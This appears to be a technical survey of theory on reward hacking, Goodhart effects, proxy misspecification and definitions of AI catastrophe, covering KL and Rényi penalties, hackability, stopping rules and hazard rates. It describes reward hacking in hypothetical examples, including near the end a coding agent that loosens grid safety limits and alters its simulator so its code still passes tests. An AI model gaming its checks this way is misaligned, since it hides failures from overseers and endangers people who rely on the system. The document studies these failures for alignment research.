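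In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later replaced KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalise rare, extreme departures much more strongly. The last column of the table shows that the policy with almost no KL penalty receives a larger Rényi penalty as its answers become more extreme. They proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, higher-order penalties also kept the proxy closer to a more trusted "gold" reward than KL did.

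The KL theorem assumes an MDP with absorbing states, in which each step appends text and every run ends in a finished answer that the model never leaves. These outcomes are recoverable, because the user can ask again and developers who kept the base model can retrain it with another penalty. A model of an agent whose actions have lasting effects could use some final states to represent permanent disasters. The part of the proof about proxy reward would still hold, but the part about true utility, V, might not, because rare and extremely harmful disasters could give V a heavy negative tail. A policy could then be far worse on average than the base model even if it almost always copied the base model's behaviour.

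### When a proxy is hackable

In reinforcement learning more generally, an agent has a policy for a whole Markov decision process (MDP). In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected discounted proxy reward but lowers the expected discounted true reward. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

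In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which have a higher combined true value, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, the proxy is not hackable because it never ranks two choices in the opposite order to their true values.

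The proxy stops being safe if the robot can randomise, because a worse policy can then score higher than a better one. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores only 0.5 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. This is because J is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that point in different directions always rank some pair of nearby points in opposite orders. Such pairs exist even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, so considering only those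 policies does not help. But for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor values them all equally.

"Bad" here can mean any decrease in true reward, however small, and the theorem does not prove that an agent will ever make the harmful switch. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. They also say it had "yet to be rigorously established" that even slight errors in a reward function could be catastrophic because agents tend to seek power.

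The proof makes no assumptions about how the environment responds to actions, so it holds with or without traps. For the workshop machine, the count of all parts is hackable with respect to the count of sound parts whether or not the machine can burn down. If it cannot, the owner might switch the controller back to low speed, but if it can, it might be too late to do so. The definition does not distinguish these cases because it compares the values of whole policies.

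### The geometry of over-optimisation

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy lowers true reward, which hackability alone does not determine. They used small artificial MDPs, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward function and a second one at random, then mixed the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true one. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

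Their explanation starts from the same linearity. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. These points fill a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

In a two-dimensional example of the failure, the shape allows x up to 1 and y up to 2, the proxy is x + y, and the true reward is x − 0.5y. The directions of the two rewards are about 72 degrees apart.

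1. The optimiser starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, which is diagonal. At (1, 1) the proxy has reached 2 and the true reward 0.5.
2. There it meets the wall at x = 1. It can raise the proxy further only by moving along the wall, in the direction of y.
3. At (1, 2) the proxy has reached its maximum of 3, and the true reward is back at 0.

If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch inside the shape raises the true reward. The path then turns at each wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance.

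Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, the optimiser should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in the best unobstructed direction. In the example, the gain is about 1.41 on the diagonal and 1 along the wall. With θ at 72 degrees, the threshold is about 1.34, so the optimiser stops at (1, 1), before the true reward falls. With θ at 30 degrees, the threshold is about 0.71, so the optimiser continues along the wall, which is safe for any true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy.

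The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the actual true reward would still rise. The rule offers no protection if the designer underestimates the angle.

In this work, a policy counts as bad if it performs worse than the best policy reached earlier in the same optimisation run, even if it is far better than the starting policy. A designer who notices the decline can return to the earlier policy. Many of the test environments contained absorbing states, including one with a cliff that the agent could fall off. But the optimisation method calculated each policy from known transition probabilities, so no agent had to enter an absorbing state to learn that it was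 bad.

The geometry still holds when some states are permanent, because the polytope exists for any transition probabilities, but permanent states limit what stopping can achieve. The rule works as described if a designer applies it to candidate policies before deploying one. If the agent learns in the real environment, the designer can restore the old policy after true reward falls, but cannot restore the environment once the agent has pushed it into a trap.

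### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of hackability with one tied to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. It is hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure loss against ordinary practice, whereas Marklund and colleagues measure it against having no agent at all. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the base-policy threshold and proves that a proxy repaired by its method is not hackable in this sense.

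In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. When humans drive, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. But autonomous cars trained to maximise it block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the base policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

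(1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, the discounted frequencies with which they visit each state and take each action. If the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, the true reward must have risen. Chi-squared is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2 in the table above, and for the same reason it penalises rare, extreme departures much more than KL does.

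Standard RLHF compares the actions that two policies take in a given state, not how often they reach that state (its occupancy). For single answers from a chatbot, the two comparisons are equivalent. Over longer horizons they can differ, because a small change in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy overweights the cost of insulin, the base policy earned a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands) and unrestricted optimisation earned −599. The usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6. Because the patients were simulated, a bad policy harmed no one and the experiment could be run again.

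The proof of this theorem also covers absorbing states, which widen the difference between the two penalties. A policy that enters an absorbing state early spends the rest of the horizon there, and its occupancy measure reflects this. A penalty on actions may reflect only the one step that led there.

The bound applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes uses. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train policies against the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. They have to make the same exception, because the reward in a state that the base policy never visits could be arbitrarily bad. A trap that careful operators have always avoided is such a state. Their records contain no evidence of how much harm entering it would do, and even a correlation of 0.99 everywhere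 else does not limit that harm.

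## Catastrophe defined as a large loss of value

The comparisons in the theorems so far do not distinguish a disappointment from a disaster. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* treats how to distinguish them as a philosophical problem in its own right. One answer is that a catastrophe is a loss nobody can undo. The main alternative is that it is a very large loss, whether or not anyone can undo it. If size is enough, a model in which nothing is permanent might still support a conclusion of catastrophe.

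### Baseline value and orthogonal value

A threshold based on the size of a loss needs a scale. In their November 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues first reject the two reference points researchers use most.

Regret measures how far an outcome falls short of the best-case value. As already described, this is a weak reference point because an agent can fall well short of it and still leave people better off.

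Worst-case value is the true value a capable agent would achieve if it set out to minimise it. The usual worry about AI, however, is that an agent pursuing some other goal does the damage as a by-product. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture. On a scale from perfection to torture, the loss of the forest might fall somewhere in the middle.

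They also considered using the score of an agent that acts at random, a common zero point in reinforcement learning. In the building game Minecraft, such an agent changes almost nothing and scores just below an agent that does nothing. In a more fragile environment, random actions could wreck everything, so the zero point would represent almost no loss in some environments and a catastrophe in others.

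Their own scale has baseline value at the top. To define it, they extend an MDP with another set of transition probabilities that describes how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent. Baseline value, written V∅, is the expected true return under those probabilities, starting from the present state.

Orthogonal value, V⊥, is further down. It is the expected true return of a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of the true reward function and whose distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. The independence condition rules out copying the present state, which carries information about what people want. People have improved it to suit themselves, and they also evolved to want things that were already there, such as oxygen. Orthogonal value is roughly the value left when a world loses every feature that fits human preferences.

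For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

Any result at or below the baseline counts as a catastrophe when η is 0, but when η is 1 the agent has to do at least as badly as the unrelated sequence. A robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to V⊥.

### A worked example on a grid

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a world whose state is one square on a 48 by 48 grid with edges that wrap round. One randomly placed square has the highest reward, close to 1, and another has the lowest, close to −1. Both effects fade with distance from those squares. Past human effort has left the present state fairly near the best square, and without an agent the state moves one step closer to it with probability 0.8 each turn. The discount factor is 0.9.

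The expected reward at the present square is about 0.41, so the discounted total would be about 4.1 if the state never changed again. Further human progress adds 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a square chosen without regard to preferences is as likely to be near the worst square as near the best. With η at 0.5, the catastrophic threshold is therefore 3.9.

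An agent that froze the world in its present state would score 4.1, just above that line. It would destroy nothing that exists, but its η would be 0.47, because the baseline counts the progress people would otherwise have made. Whether a permanent end to progress is nearly as bad as losing half of everything depends on how much progress one expects, and in this example people expect a great deal.

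The definition also applies to an average, because performance is an expected value taken before the designer knows how the agent will turn out. Suppose the baseline is 10 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that raises value to 20 with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys everything has a performance of 12, which counts as beneficial. Calling the 40% of cases in which it destroys everything "catastrophes" would require applying the threshold to each outcome separately, which the published definition does not do.

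### Does the programming language matter?

The simplest distribution in one programming language may not be the simplest in another, so Marklund and colleagues work through an example in Python. An imaginary designer wants to build a city in Minecraft. The world has a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. The formula that makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely takes 12 symbols, and a random arrangement almost certainly contains no city. The researchers argue informally that no other distribution of 12 symbols or fewer would produce a city either, since the program would have to describe the parks and buildings. A random arrangement is also very unlikely to contain the buildings shaped like giant spiders that the designer dreads most, so orthogonal value stays far above the worst case.

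They also prove that simple distributions assign little probability to complex states. If describing the city takes 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100, a distribution described in 12 symbols gives it a probability of at most about 100^−(987 − c). The constant c depends on the language, and if it exceeds 987, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. They accept that someone could construct a language in which the ideal city is the simplest state, but call such cases pathological.

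Philosophers know this problem from Solomonoff prediction, which forecasts a sequence by giving more weight to continuations with short programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives an example in which a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones on a "natural" universal machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. Defenders of the method reply that the forecasts of different machines converge as data accumulate. Convergence doesn't help with orthogonal value, which depends on a single shortest program and involves no data.

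Changing the machine can change which program is shortest, and the new shortest program may have an entirely different value. A second standard reassurance, that changing the machine shifts the bounds on a program's length by no more than a constant (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*), therefore fails too, because a shift of a few symbols can be enough. Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of machine can lead to drastic misbehaviour in AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a simplicity-based prior.

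The choice of language still affects the definition less than this suggests. The definition treats the true reward function as random because the designer has not yet worked out how to specify it. A perverse language can make one particular city the simplest state, but no single city can suit every set of tastes the designer might turn out to have. At most, a language can raise orthogonal value to that of the best single guess about what the designer wants. Every guess is worth 0 on the grid, so the language makes no difference there, but it does matter in a world where some guesses are good. For example, if a language raised orthogonal value from 0 to 6 against a baseline of 7.8, the threshold for η = 0.5 would rise from 3.9 to 6.9.

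### How much a designer would have to specify

In a March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues had already proved a theorem about when catastrophes happen, using an earlier version of the scale.

The top of that scale is contemporary value, V₀, the best expected result of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but benign. The bottom is primordial value, V̄, the best expected result of perfectly optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The November paper drops this definition of the bottom because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would do. The change makes no difference under the theorem's assumptions, because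 primordial value then equals the average reward of an arbitrary outcome.

The designer fixes the proxy r̂ once, and the agent then optimises it with full knowledge of its environment. The theorem gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward r*. If the designer trains the proxy on people's choices between pairs of options, each choice supplies at most one bit about r*.

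Let V† be the catastrophic threshold, somewhere between the two ends of the scale, and let σ̄ be the standard deviation of the true reward at the primordial end. If the agent performs at or above V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here KL(a ‖ b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The divergence grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one of them. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about. The attainability p is the highest of these probabilities.

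Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplier 1/p with a toy case. With p at one in a thousand, it works like this.

1. Chance sorts all outcomes into 1,000 groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable.
2. The designer has to finish the proxy before learning which group that is.
3. The proxy therefore needs a safe outcome at the top of its ranking in most of the groups, like a contingency plan with 1,000 entries.
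4. The rewards are independent, so information about one group is no use for another. The total is 1,000 times the bits for a single group.

### How large the bound is

They conclude that the amount of information is prohibitive, but whether it is depends on the values put into the formula. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and "primordial term" means V̄ + σ̄/2.

| Primordial term | Attainability | Bits per entry | Minimum information |
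|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 | 0.3 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in a million | 18.9 | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 | 0.3 terabytes |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a billion | 499 | 62 gigabytes |

The first row requires about 2.3 million bits, less than the plain text of a typical novel. Collecting 2.3 million human comparisons would be expensive but possible. Making safe outcomes ten billion times rarer, as in the second row, multiplies the requirement only by eight, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of that rarity. Halving attainability, however, doubles the requirement. The requirement therefore becomes prohibitive only with values far smaller than those in the first row, especially for attainability.

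The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains software for a business. An outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs, so specifying one could take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits in a full record. If safety depended on 1,000 yes-or-no facts, each of which had to have the right answer, each entry would need about 499 bits, however long the logs were. For an entry to need a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion, which would mean that almost every detail of the record mattered to safety.

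### The assumption of independent rewards

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. A designer who has judged one future has then learned nothing about the value of another, even if the two differ only by a single line in a log file. This is a severe restriction, since machine learning works only because similar cases tend to have similar answers. The assumption also builds in much of the conclusion that a proxy needs a vast number of bits. A proxy never needs more bits than a complete statement of the true reward, so the conclusion can hold only if no short statement exists. Independence rules out a short statement because the reward of every outcome has to be listed separately.

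Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound has the same form, but p is now the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in a given cell.

They argue that this helps little. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach, a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members. This condition is strong, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the bound in the first row of the table falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real systems presumably lie between these extremes. Outcomes that look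 alike may well be either all attainable or all out of reach, but outcomes of equal value need not look alike. For example, there are many different ways to keep an electricity grid running.

Both theorems also assume that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. The oxygen example in the November paper suggests that the two are related. Creatures that evolved in an environment tend to want things it can supply, so safe outcomes may be easier to reach than the model implies.

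### Goldilocks' law

In this model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. An agent that knows nothing about its environment stays at the contemporary value, while one that knows everything can fall to the primordial value, even though its proxy contains some information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues prove that an intermediate level of knowledge can be better than either extreme, and call this result Goldilocks' law.

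The agent is limited by a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, much as developers limit models in RLHF. A parameter λ sets how strongly the agent pursues the proxy despite the penalty. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. Then, for any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ let the agent beat the contemporary value.

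The proof uses a proxy made of the true reward, scaled down almost to nothing, plus random noise. At λ = 0, the agent picks one of the uninformed policies at random. A slight increase in λ shifts probability towards policies with high proxy scores. The effect of the noise cancels out on average, while the small true-reward term shifts probability towards better policies. The initial gain per unit of λ is the scaling factor times the variance in true value among the policies.

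That gain may be tiny. Suppose there are two policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. The variance of the true reward is 0.01. If the proxy is a tenth of the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, it carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the true reward, and expected true value rises from 0.5 by 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem guarantees that some useful setting exists, but gives no way to find it or to predict the gain. Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting capability also limits what an AI system can contribute.

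### Catastrophic proxies that pass a test

Cross and colleagues instead start with a scenario in which researchers train an agent until its value function passes some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world without limit. They ask whether a disastrous value function could pass the test.

In this framework, an optimiser is any procedure that takes a value function, an initial probability distribution over states of the world and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution. With no power, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the expected proxy value. As k grows without limit, the expected proxy value approaches its maximum, and nearly all the probability moves to states where the proxy is close to that maximum. Requiring nearly all the probability to move excludes the RLHF trick in which a model raises its average reward through extremely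 rare answers.

Cross and colleagues also use the term "η-catastrophic", but their η is an amount of human value, whereas Marklund and colleagues' η is a fraction of the distance between two reference points. A lower η is worse in the first definition, and a higher η is worse in the second. For Cross and colleagues, a proxy is η-catastrophic if, as power grows, every optimiser brings expected human value to η or below from every initial distribution that gives all states some probability. This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's "u-costly". Below, "ceiling" means Cross and colleagues' η. They call a proxy "catastrophic", without the η, if its ceiling is the lowest value that any state has.

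In their railway example, an agent controls two switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and collide. The agent gives the first three settings the same values but gives the collision a value of 1. The Boltzmann optimiser, a standard choice, multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × proxy value) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, it produces these results.

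| Power k | Probability of collision | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The proxy agrees with human value on three of the four states, but the correlation between the two over all four is −0.13, so the flaw would be easy to catch. In a larger system, one wrong state among millions would barely affect the correlation.

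The first theorem covers worlds with finitely many states, where the test limits the share of states on which the two value functions may disagree. Values lie between 0 and 1. If people give no state a 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the test permits even one disagreement. As in the railway example, this proxy differs from people's values only by giving the worst state a 1. A junction network with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so ruling out such a proxy would require the tolerated disagreement to be below about one in a million.

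Perfect states make the test easier to design. An optimiser might settle on any state that the proxy rates at 1, so a proxy that is disastrous under every optimiser must underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst one. If people considered 10,000 of the 1,048,576 settings perfect, a tolerance just under 1% would exclude every fully catastrophic proxy, as long as human values take at least three different levels. Proxies that fail less severely could still pass the test.

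The second theorem is about a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test samples states and requires that the two value functions rarely differ by more than a set tolerance. However strict the test, some catastrophic proxy passes it. This proxy matches human values almost everywhere but has a spike at the worst state, too narrow for the sampling to detect. Even if the researchers tested the exact worst state, the spike could be right next to it.

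Making a spike narrow gives little protection against an ideal optimiser. Suppose half of all states have a proxy value of 0.9 and a spike with a proxy value of 1 covers one state in a thousand. The Boltzmann optimiser gives the spike more probability than the good half once k passes about 62. If the spike covers only one state in a million, that threshold rises to about 131. But this optimiser reweights all states at once, including ones nobody has seen. A real system has to find the spike by search, which the theorem does not model.

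The theorem also rescales every human value function so that the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The worst state therefore scores 0 whether it is slight disappointment or extinction, and "catastrophic" applies to both. Marklund and colleagues' baseline is meant to prevent this, although it requires knowing what would happen without the agent.

### Proxies that include everything

Cross and colleagues' third model extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The proxy rises with every feature people care about but may trade one against another at the wrong rate. The agent then always ends on the Pareto frontier, where improving one feature means reducing another. The theorem is that, when the set of feasible combinations is bounded, a proxy with a given ceiling exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth no more than that ceiling to people.

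They give the example of a restaurant agent whose objective depends on the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Suppose the feasible combinations are those with m² + s² ≤ 100, where m is meals, s is satisfaction, and neither can be negative. People value each combination at m + 2s, so the best feasible one is worth about 22.4 to them. The proxy m + s²/40 also rises with both meals and satisfaction, but its maximum is at m = 10 and s = 0, which people value at 10.

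That is less than half of what was possible. As with omitted features, whether it does harm depends on the starting point, and a ceiling does not account for this. For example, an owner who started with 3 units of each, worth 9 in total, is slightly better off. The value can fall to the lowest in the whole region only if the region has an unusual shape, such as a rhombus with a corner that is both on the frontier and the worst point for people. Cross and colleagues say such shapes are possible but not very natural.

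### Possible and likely

All three theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training would produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the proxy with a spike as not particularly natural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. The result about omitted features is much stronger, because it shows that every proxy of the specified type does harm if the floors are low enough.

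Estimating how likely catastrophe is, rather than showing that it is possible, requires a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. An obvious candidate gives more weight to simpler functions, since there is evidence that neural networks favour them. A follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, explains that this has the same difficulty as orthogonal value, because the choice of prior can make the probability of any fixed event as large or as small as one likes. Reserving a one-symbol program for the disastrous function and making every other program begin with a long string of zeros makes that function likely, and doing the reverse makes it unlikely. An estimate would need evidence about which functions are simple for the training process that developers use.

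Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation, a conclusion similar to Goldilocks' law. They suggest quantilisers, agents that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of their options. If a disastrous spike covers one option in a million and the agent draws evenly from the top 1%, each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the spike. That risk might be acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one hit is 63%. How much a hit matters depends on whether people can recover from it.

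### Large losses without absorbing states

None of these models contains an explicit absorbing state. On the grid, the agent can move from any square to any other, so the environment is communicating. In the specification theorem, a policy leads directly to an outcome. In the work of Cross and colleagues, k measures power rather than time. The models therefore look like counterexamples to the claim that catastrophe requires something permanent. Kovarik and colleagues instead specify which states of a model represent extinction.

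Whether a temporary loss can be a catastrophe under a size-based definition depends on the horizon. Suppose the baseline reward is 1 per step, the orthogonal reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. The baseline value is then 10, and the threshold for η = 0.5 is 5. If an agent reduces the reward to 0 for seven steps and it then returns to 1, the value is 4.8. Under Marklund and colleagues' definition, this is a 0.5-catastrophe, although the loss is temporary. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss has to last at least 69 steps to qualify, and with 0.999 it has to last at least 693.

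If the claim is about large losses, it is therefore false for a principal with a short horizon. With a long horizon and a limit on how bad each step can be, a loss becomes large only by lasting, though it needs less time when each step is worse. At a discount factor of 0.99, five steps at a reward of −10 would be enough, just as a low floor could produce a huge loss in the model of omitted features. When the loss per step is smaller, something has to keep people from repairing the damage long enough for the total loss to become large.

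People do not repair anything in these models because the objective never changes. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal cannot correct it, so the results are not counterexamples to the claim. Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the objective as a possible solution. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer people's preferences from the environment.

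In the toy case with groups of outcomes, the multiplier 1/p arises only because the designer has to prepare for every group in advance. A designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would only need to prepare for that one, and the requirement in the first row of the table would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

How much loss a correction prevents depends on when the designer learns of the problem. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An engineer who notices before a blackout can restore the limits. After a blackout, the engineer can still correct the objective, but the size of the loss depends on how much of the grid has survived and how long it takes to restart.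 The theorem includes neither factor.

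## Catastrophe defined as a loss that cannot be undone

The harm from a blackout depends on what people can restore and how soon. The rival definition of catastrophe is a loss that no one can undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for irreparable harm of any size, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. The case for this definition is that the harm from a permanent mistake grows with the time horizon, as it did with the workshop fire.

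### The cost of a mistake that people can correct

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the environment is communicating, with diameter D. Suppose also that an agent goes wrong and someone corrects it after τ steps.

1. During those τ steps the agent earns at least 0 a step and could have earned at most 1, so it loses at most τ.
2. The mistake may have left the world in a bad state. The corrected agent heads for the state it would otherwise have been in and arrives after at most D steps on average.
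3. From there it can do everything it would have done, but D steps late. At worst it misses D steps of full reward.

The mistake therefore reduces total reward by at most τ + D, however long the horizon. The D term follows from *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012), which proves that starting in a worse state lowers the long-run total reward by at most the best average reward multiplied by the expected travel time to the better state.

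With τ = 100, D = 50 and a horizon of a million steps, the mistake reduces the agent's total reward by at most 150, or 0.015% of the highest possible total. If the mistake instead leads to an absorbing state with zero reward, the agent loses all the reward it would have received from then on, which can be the full million.

By this bound, a single mistake can lose half the total reward over a million steps only if τ + D is at least 500,000, which means that either people take very long to correct the agent or the world takes very long to recover. This makes precise the claim that catastrophe needs something permanent, but only for a single mistake and for rewards with fixed limits. An agent that repeats a 150-point mistake every 1,000 steps can lose 15% of the total reward without entering any permanent state.

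A finite diameter is a stricter condition than the argument needs, because being unable to return to a state does no harm if there is no reason to return. Bartlett and Tewari define a one-way diameter, the longest expected trip to the best state only. In a version of their example, one state gives a reward of 0.5 per step and leads with probability 0.02 per step to another that gives 1 per step for ever. Nothing leads back, so the diameter is infinite. Yet starting in the poorer state loses only 25 in expected reward, because the wait lasts 50 steps on average and each step loses 0.5.

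### A chain with and without a permanent state

An example shows how much the time horizon affects whether a loss counts as catastrophic. A system is in either a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. At each step, it moves from good to bad with probability 0.01 and from bad to good with probability 0.1. Good spells therefore last 100 steps on average and bad spells 10, so the long-run average reward is 100/110, or about 0.909.

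We now add a third state, which has a reward of 0 and no exit. At each step in the good state, the system first has a 0.001 chance of falling into this third state, and otherwise it behaves as before. The long-run average reward drops to 0 because the system eventually falls into the third state and stays there.

The table compares this change with a recoverable one, in which the system enters the ordinary bad state twice as often. All values are for a system that starts in the good state.

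| Way of counting value | Original chain | Twice as many recoverable failures | 0.001 chance of permanent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 9.55 | 9.13 | 9.47 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 91.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 910 | 835 | 477 |
| Discount factor 0.9999 | 9,092 | 8,335 | 901 |
| Long-run average | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the permanent failure and the recoverable failures do almost equal damage, so a principal with that horizon has little reason to treat the permanent failure as special. At 0.999, the permanent failure removes 48% of the value, against 8% for the recoverable failures, and at 0.9999 it removes 90%. The loss from permanent failure passes one half when the horizon reaches about 1,100 steps, which is also how long the system lasts on average before it fails permanently.

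The long-run average is the extreme case, because it would still be 0 if the chance of permanent failure were one in a trillion per step, although almost nobody plans far enough ahead for that to matter. The average is a fairly safe criterion in a communicating environment. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* notes that the best total over T steps there differs from T times the best average by an amount of order D. With the permanent state, T times the average is 0 for every T, but the chain earns 1,000 on average before it fails. A theorem about average reward can therefore make a permanent state look decisive when it has hardly any effect within the period people care about.

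### Hazard rates and survival

The 0.001 in the chain is a hazard rate, the probability per step of entering an absorbing state. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, write the probability of surviving t steps as the product (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)...(1 − εₜ₋₁), where each ε is the hazard at one step. With a constant hazard of 0.001, survival is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and about 0.005% after 10,000. Keeping survival at 99% over a million steps requires a hazard of about one in 100 million. If someone resets the environment every 100 steps, the chance of entering the absorbing state stays at 9.5% in each run, and the next run starts afresh.

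An agent can be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually even if the hazard at each step falls towards zero. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which goes to 0. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance stays above one half. As long as no single hazard equals 1, the probability of surviving for ever is positive exactly when the hazards add up to a finite total. For this reason Plaut and colleagues ask for the total probability of catastrophe to approach zero, not just the average probability per step.

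In continuous time, if catastrophes occur at a constant rate Λ, the probability of at least one over a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this formula to argue that when an irreversible event leaves no time to react, adding monitors or making them more sensitive does not change its probability. In terms of the earlier bound, faster detection shortens τ, which limits the loss from a recoverable mistake but cannot undo a fire that has destroyed the machine. A compulsory delay before an irreversible action takes effect can help by giving people time to stop it.

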